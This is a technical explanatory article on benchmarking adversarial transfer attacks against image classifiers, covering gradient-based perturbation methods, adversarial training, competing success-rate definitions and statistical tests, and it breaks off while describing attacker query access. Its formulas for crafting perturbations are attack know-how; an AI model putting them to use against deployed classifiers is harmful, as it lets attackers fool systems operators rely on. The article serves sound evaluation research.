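# Benchmarking adversarial transfer attacks: comparing methods fairly across models, norms and perturbation budgets

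## Transfer attacks and the settings that shape a comparison

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually by adding a small perturbation, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In a well-known example from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a neural network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after the researchers add a faint pattern of noise. Most research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually test them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

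An adversarial image that fools one model often fools another, even when their architectures differ. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker target a model without access to its internals. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose internals are accessible, and then submits it to the target model. Some papers call the surrogate the "source" or "substitute" and the target the "victim".

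In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and found that some fail to beat established baselines when all are run under the same settings. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues describe the same problem for gradient-based attacks in general, where each new method outperforms its predecessors in its own experimental set-up, with its own code and computing budget.

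### Goals and access

Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model gives to image $x$, $y$ the correct label and $x'$ the altered image. An untargeted attack succeeds when $f(x') \neq y$, so any wrong label counts. A targeted attack succeeds only when $f(x') = t$, where $t$ is a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, 999 labels satisfy the first condition and only one satisfies the second. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two attacks also differ in the kind of change they need. Many directions of change, including random ones, will push an image out of its class, whereas a targeted attack has to move it in a specific direction that carries features of the chosen class.

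Transfer attacks differ from other attacks in how much access the attacker has to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target, including its weights, and can compute directly which pixel changes raise its error. In a query-based attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can send the target a limited number of inputs and use its outputs to adjust the image. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the target's output probabilities, from decision-based attacks, which use only its top label. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer attack as one in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models and builds the image without querying the target.

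Transfer attacks send the target no queries, which helps the attacker because the operator of a service can flag a stream of suspicious inputs. But a transfer attacker doesn't learn whether the image works until delivering it, while someone who queries the target finds out along the way. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks, like the other known black-box methods (those that don't use the target's internals), carry no guarantee of success. Query-based attacks also tend to succeed more often than transfer attacks, according to *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that combine the two approaches by building the image on several surrogates and then refining it with a few queries to the target.

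Researchers still debate why an adversarial image built on one network can also fool another. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories. One is that models trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the label changes. Another is that transfer depends on how closely the two models' gradients align and how smooth the surrogate's loss is. These explanations are compatible, and most of the techniques below grew out of one of them.

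### Budgets and the basic updates

Without a limit on the perturbation, the attacker could simply replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. The perturbation budget ε sets that limit, in a stated norm. Treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel; a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 of them. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change:

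$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \epsilon$$

The images that satisfy such a condition form a norm ball around $x$. Papers usually give L∞ budgets as fractions of 255 because image files commonly store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every value change by up to eight levels. An L2 budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly, and an L2 budget of 5 has no exact L∞ equivalent.

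Within the ball, the attacker looks for the image on which the surrogate does worst. Let $f_s$ be the surrogate and $\mathcal{L}$ its loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(f_s(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $p$ is ∞ or 2. For a targeted attack, the simplest version minimises the loss with respect to $t$ instead. Three update rules form the base of most of the literature, and all three come from the L∞ setting.

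The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_s(x), y)\right)$$

The iterative version, I-FGSM, splits this into $T$ smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

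$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left( x'_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_s(x'_t), y)\right) \right)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the ball. With ε = 16/255 and ten steps, the usual step size α = ε/T is 1.6/255. Under an L2 budget, attackers commonly replace the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its L2 norm. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar but starts from a random point in the ball. The names are used loosely, though. Zhao and colleagues call their baseline PGD, although their formula starts from the unaltered image.

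I-FGSM overfits its surrogate because its repeated steps climb to a local maximum of that one network's loss, and another network, even one of similar accuracy, can have quite different decision boundaries around the same image. Wang and colleagues compared it with the one-step FGSM, using adversarial examples built on a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of images and I-FGSM on 99.6%. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network not used to build the images, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% and I-FGSM on 36.5%. FGSM also transferred better to each of the other six standard models they tested.

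MI-FGSM, the momentum version, recovers much of the lost transfer. The attacker keeps a running sum of past gradients and takes the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_s(x'_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_s(x'_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left( x'_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1}) \right)$$

The decay factor μ controls how much weight older gradients keep, and setting it to zero turns the method into I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. Directions that help repeatedly along the path accumulate, while those that help at only one point tend to cancel out. In the same test, MI-FGSM reached 57.9% on VGG-16 and still fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images. Zhao and colleagues write the update without the division, which gives steps with large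 gradients more influence, so results labeled "MI" in different papers can come from slightly different calculations.

### Families of improvement

Later attacks mostly keep this loop and change one part of it. Gradient stabilisation methods, which include MI-FGSM, change how the attacker combines gradients from different steps. Some also look ahead along the current direction. Input augmentation attacks transform the image before computing each gradient so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions. DI randomly resizes and pads the image, while TI shifts it. Attacks with feature losses increase the difference between the surrogate's intermediate activations for the original and altered images, because inner layers are thought to be more similar across networks than final outputs are. Other attacks change the surrogate itself, by retraining it or by rerouting gradients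 through its skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a block of layers. Ensemble attacks use several surrogates at once, which favours perturbations that work on all of them. Generator attacks replace the loop with a second network, trained on additional images, that produces a perturbation for any image in a single pass.

Researchers don't always agree on which of these families an attack belongs to. Variance tuning (VT), for example, averages gradients over noisy neighbours of the image and uses the result to correct the current gradient. Wang and colleagues class it as gradient-based, and Zhao and colleagues as input augmentation. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the TA-Bench benchmark, puts it in a group called gradient computation, together with the feature losses. If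 a benchmark compares attacks mainly within their own family, the classification affects which other attacks VT is compared with.

Ideas from different families can also be combined. An attack that changes the loss or the surrogate still needs an optimisation back-end, which consists of an update rule and perhaps some augmentations. Wang and colleagues build most of their non-gradient families on MI-FGSM. Li and colleagues searched for the strongest combination of augmentations and momentum, and they recommend it as the back-end for testing new losses and surrogates. They worry that a new idea may look good on plain I-FGSM but add little beyond what standard augmentation would provide.

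### Adversarial training

The main defence works on the target's side. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct label for the attacked images. In its standard form this is a nested optimisation over the model's parameters θ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

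The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from above, which the developer solves approximately with a few gradient steps. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. Models trained this way usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by how well they withstand AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For ImageNet under L∞, it fixes the budget at 4/255. Training also uses its own perturbation budget, so "robust" always means robust under a particular norm and ε.

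Much of the transfer literature developed separately from this work. Djilani and colleagues observe that designers of black-box attacks still test them with large budgets, small architectures and targets without adversarial training.

### What a reported success rate depends on

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial examples that fool the target, though papers differ on which images they count. It helps to write the score as a function of everything that goes into it:

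$$\text{ASR} = S(A, f_s, f_t, D, p, \epsilon, T, \pi)$$

$A$ is the attack together with its back-end, $f_s$ the surrogate or surrogates, $f_t$ the target, $D$ the set of images, $p$ the norm, ε the budget, $T$ the number of iterations and π the preprocessing that the target applies to an image before classifying it. Claiming that attack A is better than attack B means comparing two values of $S$ computed with only the first argument changed. The claim holds for the chosen values of the other seven arguments but may fail for different values, because the arguments interact. Similarly, in *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack*, Maho (2023) argues that the input, the source model and the attack together determine whether an example transfers.

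Published studies differ widely in these settings. Djilani and colleagues tabulated the experiments behind the ten theories of transferability and gave the smallest budget in each. These range from L2 budgets of 1 and 4 on small images of handwritten digits to an L2 budget of 15 and an L∞ budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, and no two of the ten share both a dataset and a budget. The number of surrogates also varies. Among eight ensemble attacks that Brau and colleagues surveyed, most used three or four surrogates, one used ten and one used twenty.

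The image set matters partly because of its size. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from sampling alone, compared with about 0.7 with 5,000. Two attacks run on the same images share much of that error. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) drew five random ImageNet subsets with one image per class and concluded that such a set reliably reflects an attack's performance. Researchers also choose whether to keep only clean-correct images, which the compared models classify correctly before any attack.

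The effect of the number of iterations depends on the step size. TA-Bench runs 100 steps of 1/255 inside an L∞ ball of 8/255, so a perturbation can reach the edge after eight steps, leaving 92 to adjust it within the ball. In the ten-step setting of Wang and colleagues, it can reach the edge only if every step goes in the same direction. The computation per iteration also varies, because some augmentation attacks average the gradients of several transformed copies at each step. Li and colleagues allow one copy per step to limit computation.

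Two careful benchmarks made opposite choices about preprocessing. A ResNet-50 normally resizes an image to 256×256 and then crops the central 224×224, which shifts and blurs a perturbation and cuts off its edges. Li and colleagues keep each target's official pipeline, assume that the attacker does not know it, and criticise earlier studies for feeding adversarial images straight into the network. Zhao and colleagues do feed them straight in, because they count input preprocessing as a type of defence and test it separately. Both choices are defensible, but success rates from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

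The following table gives the settings of six benchmarks. Two of them use both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes.

| Benchmark | Images | Norm and budget | Surrogates | Targets | Iterations and other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-Bench, Li and colleagues | 5,000 from ImageNet, clean-correct for all targets | L∞ 8/255; L2 5 | Ten, including convolutional networks and vision transformers | 25 models in all, surrogates included | 100 iterations; step 1/255 (L∞) or 1 (L2); each target's own preprocessing |
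| 2026 review, Wang and colleagues | 1,000 ImageNet-compatible, resized to 224×224 | L∞ 16/255 | ResNet-50 by default | Eight standard models (ResNet-50 among them), five defences | 10 iterations untargeted, 300 targeted; step 1.6/255 |
| RobustBlack, Djilani and colleagues | 5,000 from ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | Standard and robust models | Eight defences, including leading RobustBench models | 13 attacks, both transfer-based and query-based |
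| BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 ImageNet-compatible; 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L2 | Five on ImageNet, four on CIFAR-10 | ImageNet: 14 standard, three adversarially trained; CIFAR-10: eight and one | Untargeted and targeted attacks under each norm |
| TransferBench, Brau and colleagues | ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | Norm and ε specified for each evaluation | Ensembles, from the target's model family or from other families | 11 models, some of them robust | Equal query budgets; baselines without query refinement |
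| Zhao and colleagues | 5,000 from ImageNet, clean-correct for four convolutional networks | L∞ 16/255 | ResNet-50 in the main comparison | Four standard models, 11 defences | Enough iterations for convergence; no preprocessing of adversarial images by default |

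## How attack success is measured

The six benchmarks in the table above all report how often attacks work, but they differ in which images they count and which answers from the target model they accept as a success. For a standard model that gets nearly every image right, the choice of definition changes the result by a few percentage points. For a robust model, which usually makes many errors on unaltered images too, the same experiment can give 5% under one definition and 41% under another.

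### Definitions in use

Take $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let $x'_i$ be the adversarial version of $x_i$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In their 2026 review, Wang, Ge and colleagues count every wrong answer over all images:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f_t(x'_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

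This measure needs only the target's answers to the adversarial images. It also counts images that the target got wrong before they were altered. The review's formal description of an attack requires the model to classify the original image correctly, $f(x) = y$, but the formula for the success rate omits that condition.

In RobustBlack, Djilani and colleagues compare the target's answer with its own earlier answer instead of the correct label:

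$$\text{ASR}_{\text{changed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f_t(x'_i) \neq f_t(x_i)\right]$$

Attack success can be measured by how often the attack changes the target's label. This is used instead of accuracy under attack because models differ in their accuracy on unaltered images, and accuracy under attack depends on both that and the model's resistance. An image that gets the same wrong label before and after the attack doesn't count as a success. An image that moves from one wrong label to another does, as does the occasional image that moves from a wrong label to the correct one.

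Other researchers drop the target's earlier errors altogether. If $C$ is the set of clean-correct images, those with $f_t(x_i) = y_i$, the rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{cc}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[f_t(x'_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

Most readers probably take "attack success rate" to mean the share of a model's correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones.

An evaluation can instead report the target's accuracy on the adversarial images, which equals $1 - \text{ASR}_{\text{all}}$, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* for an Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with accuracy on the unaltered images as a baseline. They reported both top-1 accuracy, where the model's first answer must be correct, and top-5 accuracy, where the correct label must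 be among its five most likely answers. Even the smallest budget they tried halved top-1 accuracy and reduced top-5 accuracy by about 40%.

Li and colleagues use target accuracy in TA-Bench because it lets researchers add a model later by running it on the existing adversarial images. A sensible success rate often requires every target to classify the unaltered images correctly, so adding a target would mean choosing new images and recomputing the old results. All of TA-Bench's current targets classify its 5,000 unaltered images correctly, so a target's accuracy under attack and the attack's success rate on correctly classified images add up to 100%. They would not for a new target that misclassifies some of the 5,000 before any attack.

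Work on defences uses a related measure called robust accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks. Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a transfer attack usually gives a loose bound because the attacker never sees the target's gradients.

A targeted attack succeeds when $f_t(x'_i) = t_i$, where $t_i$ is the class chosen for image $i$. The model's errors on clean images then matter very little, because they rarely match the chosen class. Commercial services that use their own label sets need a different criterion. Some researchers report success as a function of distortion rather than at one budget.

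### One experiment under each definition

Suppose a robust model gets 380 of 1,000 images wrong before the attack. Afterwards it still gets those 380 wrong, along with 30 more.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers over all images | 410 / 1,000 | 41.0% |
| Changed answers, if the 380 wrong labels stay the same | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Changed answers, if 40 of the 380 switch to another wrong label | 70 / 1,000 | 7.0% |
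| Errors on clean-correct images | 30 / 620 | 4.8% |
| Target accuracy after the attack | 590 / 1,000 | 59.0%, down from 62.0% |

If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the all-images rate follows from the clean-correct rate and the target's accuracy $a$ on unaltered images:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = (1 - a) + a \cdot \text{ASR}_{\text{cc}}$$

Even a useless attack scores $1 - a$. The factor $a$ also shrinks the differences between attacks. With $a = 0.62$, two attacks that are 10 points apart on clean-correct images are 6.2 points apart over all images. The order of the attacks on a single target stays the same, so these effects matter little to a reader who only wants to rank attacks on that model.

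The order of targets can change, though, depending on whether all errors count or only errors on images the model classified correctly before the attack. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared two fast forms of adversarial training on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. One takes a single FGSM step from a random starting point for each batch of images. The other, called "free" training, gets the weight update and the perturbation update from the same gradient computation. Under a strong white-box attack, accuracy fell from 55.45% to 30.18% for the FGSM-trained model and from 60.42% to 31.08% for the "free" model. The "free" model does slightly better when all errors count, with 68.9% of images misclassified against 69.8%. On clean-correct images it does worse, because the attack caused errors on about 48.6% of them, compared with 45.6% for the FGSM-trained model.

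The same mismatch appears within RobustBlack. RobustBlack lists a robust accuracy of 25.32% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, so 74.7% of the model's answers are wrong after the attack. It also reports a success rate of 50.53% for AutoAttack on the same model. Both figures are reasonable, but if they appeared in separate papers, a reader comparing them would see a 24-point gap that has little to do with the attack.

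When success is averaged over several targets, the all-images rate weights each target's clean-correct rate by that target's accuracy, so a robust model with 60% accuracy counts for less than a standard one with 80%. Two attacks with similar averages can therefore rank in a different order under the two definitions.

### The nearly constant column in the 2026 review

The floor seems to explain why very different attacks appear to score almost the same on one of the 13 test models in the review by Wang, Ge and colleagues. That model is adversarially trained, and FGSM scores 40.0% on it, I-FGSM 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks they ran from a ResNet-50 surrogate, 14 score between 39.7% and 41.2% on this model. On VGG-16, the same 14 attacks range from 36.5% to 72.6%.

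Read literally, the column would make adversarial training counterproductive, since I-FGSM scores only 7.5% on an undefended vision transformer (ViT).

For this model, the review cites Wong and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The 2/255 version classifies 60.90% of unaltered images correctly and the 4/255 version classifies 55.45%, so their error rates on unaltered images are about 39% and 45%. The review doesn't specify the version, but the 39% figure is very close to the flat part of the column, probably because weak transfer attacks add almost nothing to the model's ordinary errors.

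This is an inference from numbers in two papers, neither of which states it. The match is approximate because Wong and colleagues measured accuracy on a different set of images from the review's 1,000. The lowest rate on the robust model in any of the review's untargeted tables is 38.4%, for a generator attack called ADA. That suggests the floor on those 1,000 images is a little under 39%, unless ADA happens to correct a few of the model's errors. Running the model once on the unaltered images would measure the floor directly.

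The size of the floor matters a lot for the weak attacks. With a floor of 39.1%, I-FGSM overturns about 1.0% of the model's right answers and MI-FGSM about 2.5%. With a floor of 38.4%, the figures are 2.1% and 3.6%. GRA, the strongest gradient-based attack on this target, scores 49.7% in the table and overturns roughly 17% to 18% of right answers with either floor. That is at least eight times I-FGSM's share, but I-FGSM's printed rate of 39.7% makes the difference look modest.

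Two other results in the review fit the same explanation. Weak attacks also have nearly equal success rates against randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The rates are 26.8% for FGSM, 26.2% for I-FGSM and 27.4% for MI-FGSM. When Wang, Ge and colleagues test targeted attacks, for which ordinary errors hardly count, success rates against the adversarially trained model drop almost to zero, with eight of the nine attacks based on input transformations at 0.2% or less. The exception is OPS at 45.2%, which is hard to reconcile with its 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16 and with the review's conclusion that all the targeted attacks have limited effect on defences. Targeted attacks are harder in any case, so the drop is only weak support for the explanation.

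*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, since it counts only clean-correct images. It transfers adversarial examples from an undefended ResNet-50 to a robust ResNet-50. PGD succeeded on 0.4% of images, and six more elaborate attacks succeeded on between 0.6% and 2.2%. The perturbation budget was 4/255, a quarter of the review's, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they show how low the success rate against a robust target can be when clean errors are excluded.

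### Clean-correct subsets

Researchers can restrict a test to clean-correct images in two ways. They can keep, for each target, the images that this target classifies correctly. Each target then has its own set of images, so some of the difference between two targets may come from the images. Or they can keep only the images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly, called a common clean-correct subset. Li and colleagues do this, as do Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who use 500 images that all their surrogates and targets classify correctly so that existing errors don't count as attack successes.

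A common subset of images that every target classifies correctly removes the floor and lets every attack face the same images on every target, but it also changes what the test measures. These images are probably clear, typical pictures, and they may lie further from the decision boundary than average. If so, attacks would succeed less often on them than on a random sample of the images that a single target gets right. The least accurate target excludes the most images. If a robust model with 60.9% accuracy is among the targets, the subset can contain at most 60.9% of the original images, and it leaves out all the harder images that the standard models classify correctly but the robust model doesn't.

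The clean-correct subset also depends on the list of models. Adding one model can remove images and change every rate already published. This problem led Li and colleagues to prefer accuracy. Two papers that report "clean-correct" rates with the same surrogate and budget may therefore use quite different images.

The two 2026 papers report very different results for the same attacks in similar tests. Both start from the 1,000-image ImageNet-compatible set, use the same public code library for the attacks, and include a test with an undefended ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. On a vision transformer, the MEF attack reaches 68.4% in the review and 33.8% in *Shared Vulnerabilities*, while OPS reaches 90.6% and 65.0%, respectively.

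Errors on unaltered images can explain only a small part of this, because the review's transformer misclassifies just 7.5% of images under I-FGSM, including those it got wrong before the attack. The selection of images could account for some of the rest. But the step sizes also differ (1.6/255 in the review, 4/255 in the other paper), and the two groups may have used different trained versions of the transformer. The published numbers aren't enough to separate these causes. Papers can make this easier by reporting each target's accuracy on unaltered images and the number of images left after selection.

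### What else enters the score

Some averages include the surrogate, where the attacker has full access and almost any iterative attack succeeds. In the review by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the final column averages all 13 models, including the ResNet-50 surrogate. That average is 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, so the gap in actual transfer is almost three times as large.

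Including the surrogate in the average can reverse the ranking of two attacks. IAA, which changes the surrogate's activation functions, averages 48.1% across 13 models, against 47.0% for MTA. One of the 13 is IAA's own surrogate, a ResNet-50, which it fools every time. MTA trains its own surrogate, so it has to transfer to the ResNet-50, where it reaches 68.7%. On the other 12 models, MTA leads 45.2% to 43.7%.

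Including surrogate models in the average inflates the success rate more for ensemble attacks, because four of the 13 models are surrogates. The basic ensemble attack has an average success rate of 66.8% over all 13 models and 52.2% over the nine that aren't surrogates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report the white-box rate separately and leave it out of the average.

They also use a normalised rate for comparing targets of different strength. It divides the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate that the same attack achieves on the target:

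$$\text{nTASR} = \frac{\text{TASR}}{\text{WASR}_t}$$

A low transfer rate may only mean that the target resists the attack even when the attacker has full access. Dividing the transfer rate by the success rate with full access accounts for this. A normalised rate near 1 means that transfer works about as well as direct access.

The normalised transfer rate, an attack's transfer success rate divided by its white-box success rate on the target, is useful for comparing targets under one attack. It can mislead when comparing attacks, because a weak white-box attack makes the denominator small. In transfers from a robust ConvNeXt-B to a robust ResNet-50, PGD succeeded on 6.8% of images and OPS on 8.8%. With direct access to the ResNet-50, PGD reached 32.2% and OPS 13.4%. The normalised rates are therefore about 0.21 for PGD and 0.66 for OPS, a threefold difference that comes mostly from OPS's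 poor white-box result.

Preprocessing also affects the measured success rate. Li and colleagues built I-FGSM examples on a ResNet-50 under an L∞ budget of 8/255 and submitted them to the targets with and without each target's own resizing and cropping pipeline. Average target accuracy was 86.16% without the pipeline and 87.79% with it. The difference is only 1.63 points, but it lowers the success rate from 13.84% to 12.21%, a drop of nearly an eighth. They saw the same pattern with other surrogates and attacks, and concluded that skipping the pipeline overstates how vulnerable the targets are.

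Li and colleagues chose images that the targets classify correctly. If they made that choice with the official pipelines in place, removing a pipeline could cause a few errors on unaltered images too, and part of the 1.63 points might then be unrelated to the perturbation. Measuring accuracy on the unaltered images with and without the pipelines would show how much.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

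Even with a fixed definition, a success rate measured on a limited number of images is an estimate. If the true rate is $p$ and the $N$ images are a random sample, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error of a measured success rate $p$ is largest at $p = 50\%$. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. When two attacks are tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single rate. With 1,000 images per attack and success rates near 50%, a gap of less than roughly 4.4 points could therefore easily be due to chance.

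Comparisons of attacks almost always use the same images, which allows a more sensitive test. Some images are easy to attack and others hard, and both attacks face the same mix. In a paired test, only the images on which the attacks disagree carry information. Let $b$ be the number of images that attack A fools and B doesn't, and $c$ the number that B fools and A doesn't. If the attacks are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard method for this situation, compares

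$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

with 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. For small counts, one can compute the coin-toss probability exactly.

Suppose attack A fools the model on 520 of 1,000 images and attack B on 500. If they disagree on 60 images, with only A succeeding on 40 and only B on 20, then $z = 2.6$ and A's advantage is probably real. If they disagree on 200, split 110 to 90, then $z = 1.4$ and the same two-point lead could well be luck. A reader can't tell which case applies from the success rates alone.

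The two success totals are still sometimes enough to determine significance. If they differ by five images or fewer, the result can't be significant, since even five disagreements that all favour A give a two-sided p-value of about 6% under the coin-toss assumption. The number of disagreements, $b + c$, can't exceed the number of images, $N$, so a gap in success rate larger than about $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ is significant whatever the overlap.

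| Images | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval | Gap never significant | Gap always significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 | 5 points or less | above about 20 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 | 1 point or less | above about 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 | 0.5 points or less | above about 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 | 0.1 points or less | above about 2.8 |

For the last two columns, the answer depends on the image-by-image results, which papers rarely print. If papers listed which images each attack fooled, anyone could run the test.

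When success rates are averaged over several targets, the unit of observation is still the image. Testing twelve targets on 1,000 images doesn't give 12,000 independent observations, because an image that is easy to attack on one model is often easy to attack on another. A sound way to compare two attacks is to score each image by the share of targets each attack fools on it, then compute the standard error from the per-image differences between the two scores. The same applies to TA-Bench's averages over many surrogates.

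Repeating an attack on the same images does not measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images. Djilani and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.00 for MI-FGSM on robust models, because MI-FGSM has no random step and gives the same result on every run. For a success rate of 1% on 5,000 images, the standard error from the choice of images is about 0.14 percentage points, larger than most of the standard deviations they report for transfer attacks on their strongest models.

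### Gaps too small to rank attacks

Many published differences fall below these limits or close to them.

| Comparison | Published rates | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and I-FGSM on the adversarially trained model, Wang, Ge and colleagues | 40.0% and 39.7% | 3 of 1,000 |
| MI-FGSM and I-FGSM on the same model | 40.6% and 39.7% | 9 of 1,000 |
| MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM on a robust Swin-L transformer, Djilani and colleagues | 0.56% and 0.55% | less than 1 of 5,000 |
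| OPS and PGD among four robust classifiers, Wang, Zheng and colleagues | 5.9% and 5.8% | 5 successes in 6,000 trials |
| Best and third-best back-end in TA-Bench, Li and colleagues | target accuracy 42.42% and 42.46% | about 2 of 5,000 per pair of models |

No statistical test could distinguish FGSM from I-FGSM on the adversarially trained model. MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM on that model would be significant only if I-FGSM fooled at most four images that MI-FGSM missed. Li and colleagues describe the gap between their top three back-ends as marginal. These back-ends differ only in the type of momentum, and any of them would serve equally well.

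Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the near-tie between OPS and PGD as evidence that specialised attack design contributes little to transfer among robust models. The data support the claim that OPS has no large advantage, but they can't show that the two attacks are equal, because a 6% success rate on 500 images has a standard error of about one percentage point. The better attack also varies by model pair, with OPS leading by 2.2 points from ConvNeXt-B to ViT-B and PGD leading by 1.8 points from ViT-B to Swin-B.

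Two attacks with the same average success rate can also differ widely on individual targets. In the review, PI-FGSM and GI-FGSM both average 44.7%. PI-FGSM scores 38.3% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, compared with 16.6% for GI-FGSM. On Visformer, a vision transformer, PI-FGSM scores 25.3% and GI-FGSM 37.5%. Both gaps are far larger than sampling error on 1,000 images would explain.

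Small leads also need caution when a table holds many attacks. The review's 27 gradient-based attacks form 351 pairs. If all 27 were equally good, a 5% test on every pair would produce about 18 significant differences on average. *Shared Vulnerabilities* reports average success rates of 51.4% for BFA, 50.2% for AWT and 49.4% for MEF at 16/255, over three undefended targets and 500 images. The review ranks them in the opposite order, with MEF at 77.5%, AWT at 74.4% and BFA at 71.6%. It used different targets and images, and the one- and two-point leads in the smaller test are too narrow to contradict its wider gaps.

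## What the attacker is assumed to know

Even with the same images, perturbation budget and success criterion, one attack can have a much easier task than another. An attacker who may send the target 1,000 queries has an easier task than one who may send none, and twenty surrogates help more than four. When a paper compares a new attack that uses surrogates and queries with an older one that uses only queries, the gap in success rate reflects the surrogates as well as the new idea.

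A setting grants the attacker a set of resources $K$, and attack $A$ needs a set $K(A)$. Any attack with $K(A) \subseteq K$ can fairly be compared in that setting, because an attacker can always ignore information. But an older attack that leaves part of $K$ unused is a weak baseline until someone adapts it to use the rest. An attack that needs something outside $K$ can't run in that setting, so its success rate doesn't belong in the same ranking.

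### Queries, answers and data

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by the knowledge each requires, using a taxonomy with four axes. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research.

Query access is the ability to query the target before submitting the final image. An attacker who can't send test files to a victim's malware scanner has no such access, and neither does the zero-query attacker defined in *Defense That Attacks*. Rate limits, fees or the risk of detection may cap the number of queries. An attacker can query without limit when the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the model's parameters.

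Targets return answers at three levels of detail. A hard-label service returns only the predicted class, a top-k service returns confidence scores for the k most likely classes, and a full-score service returns scores for every class. Most commercial services are top-k. Clarifai's image models, for example, return scores for at most 200 classes.

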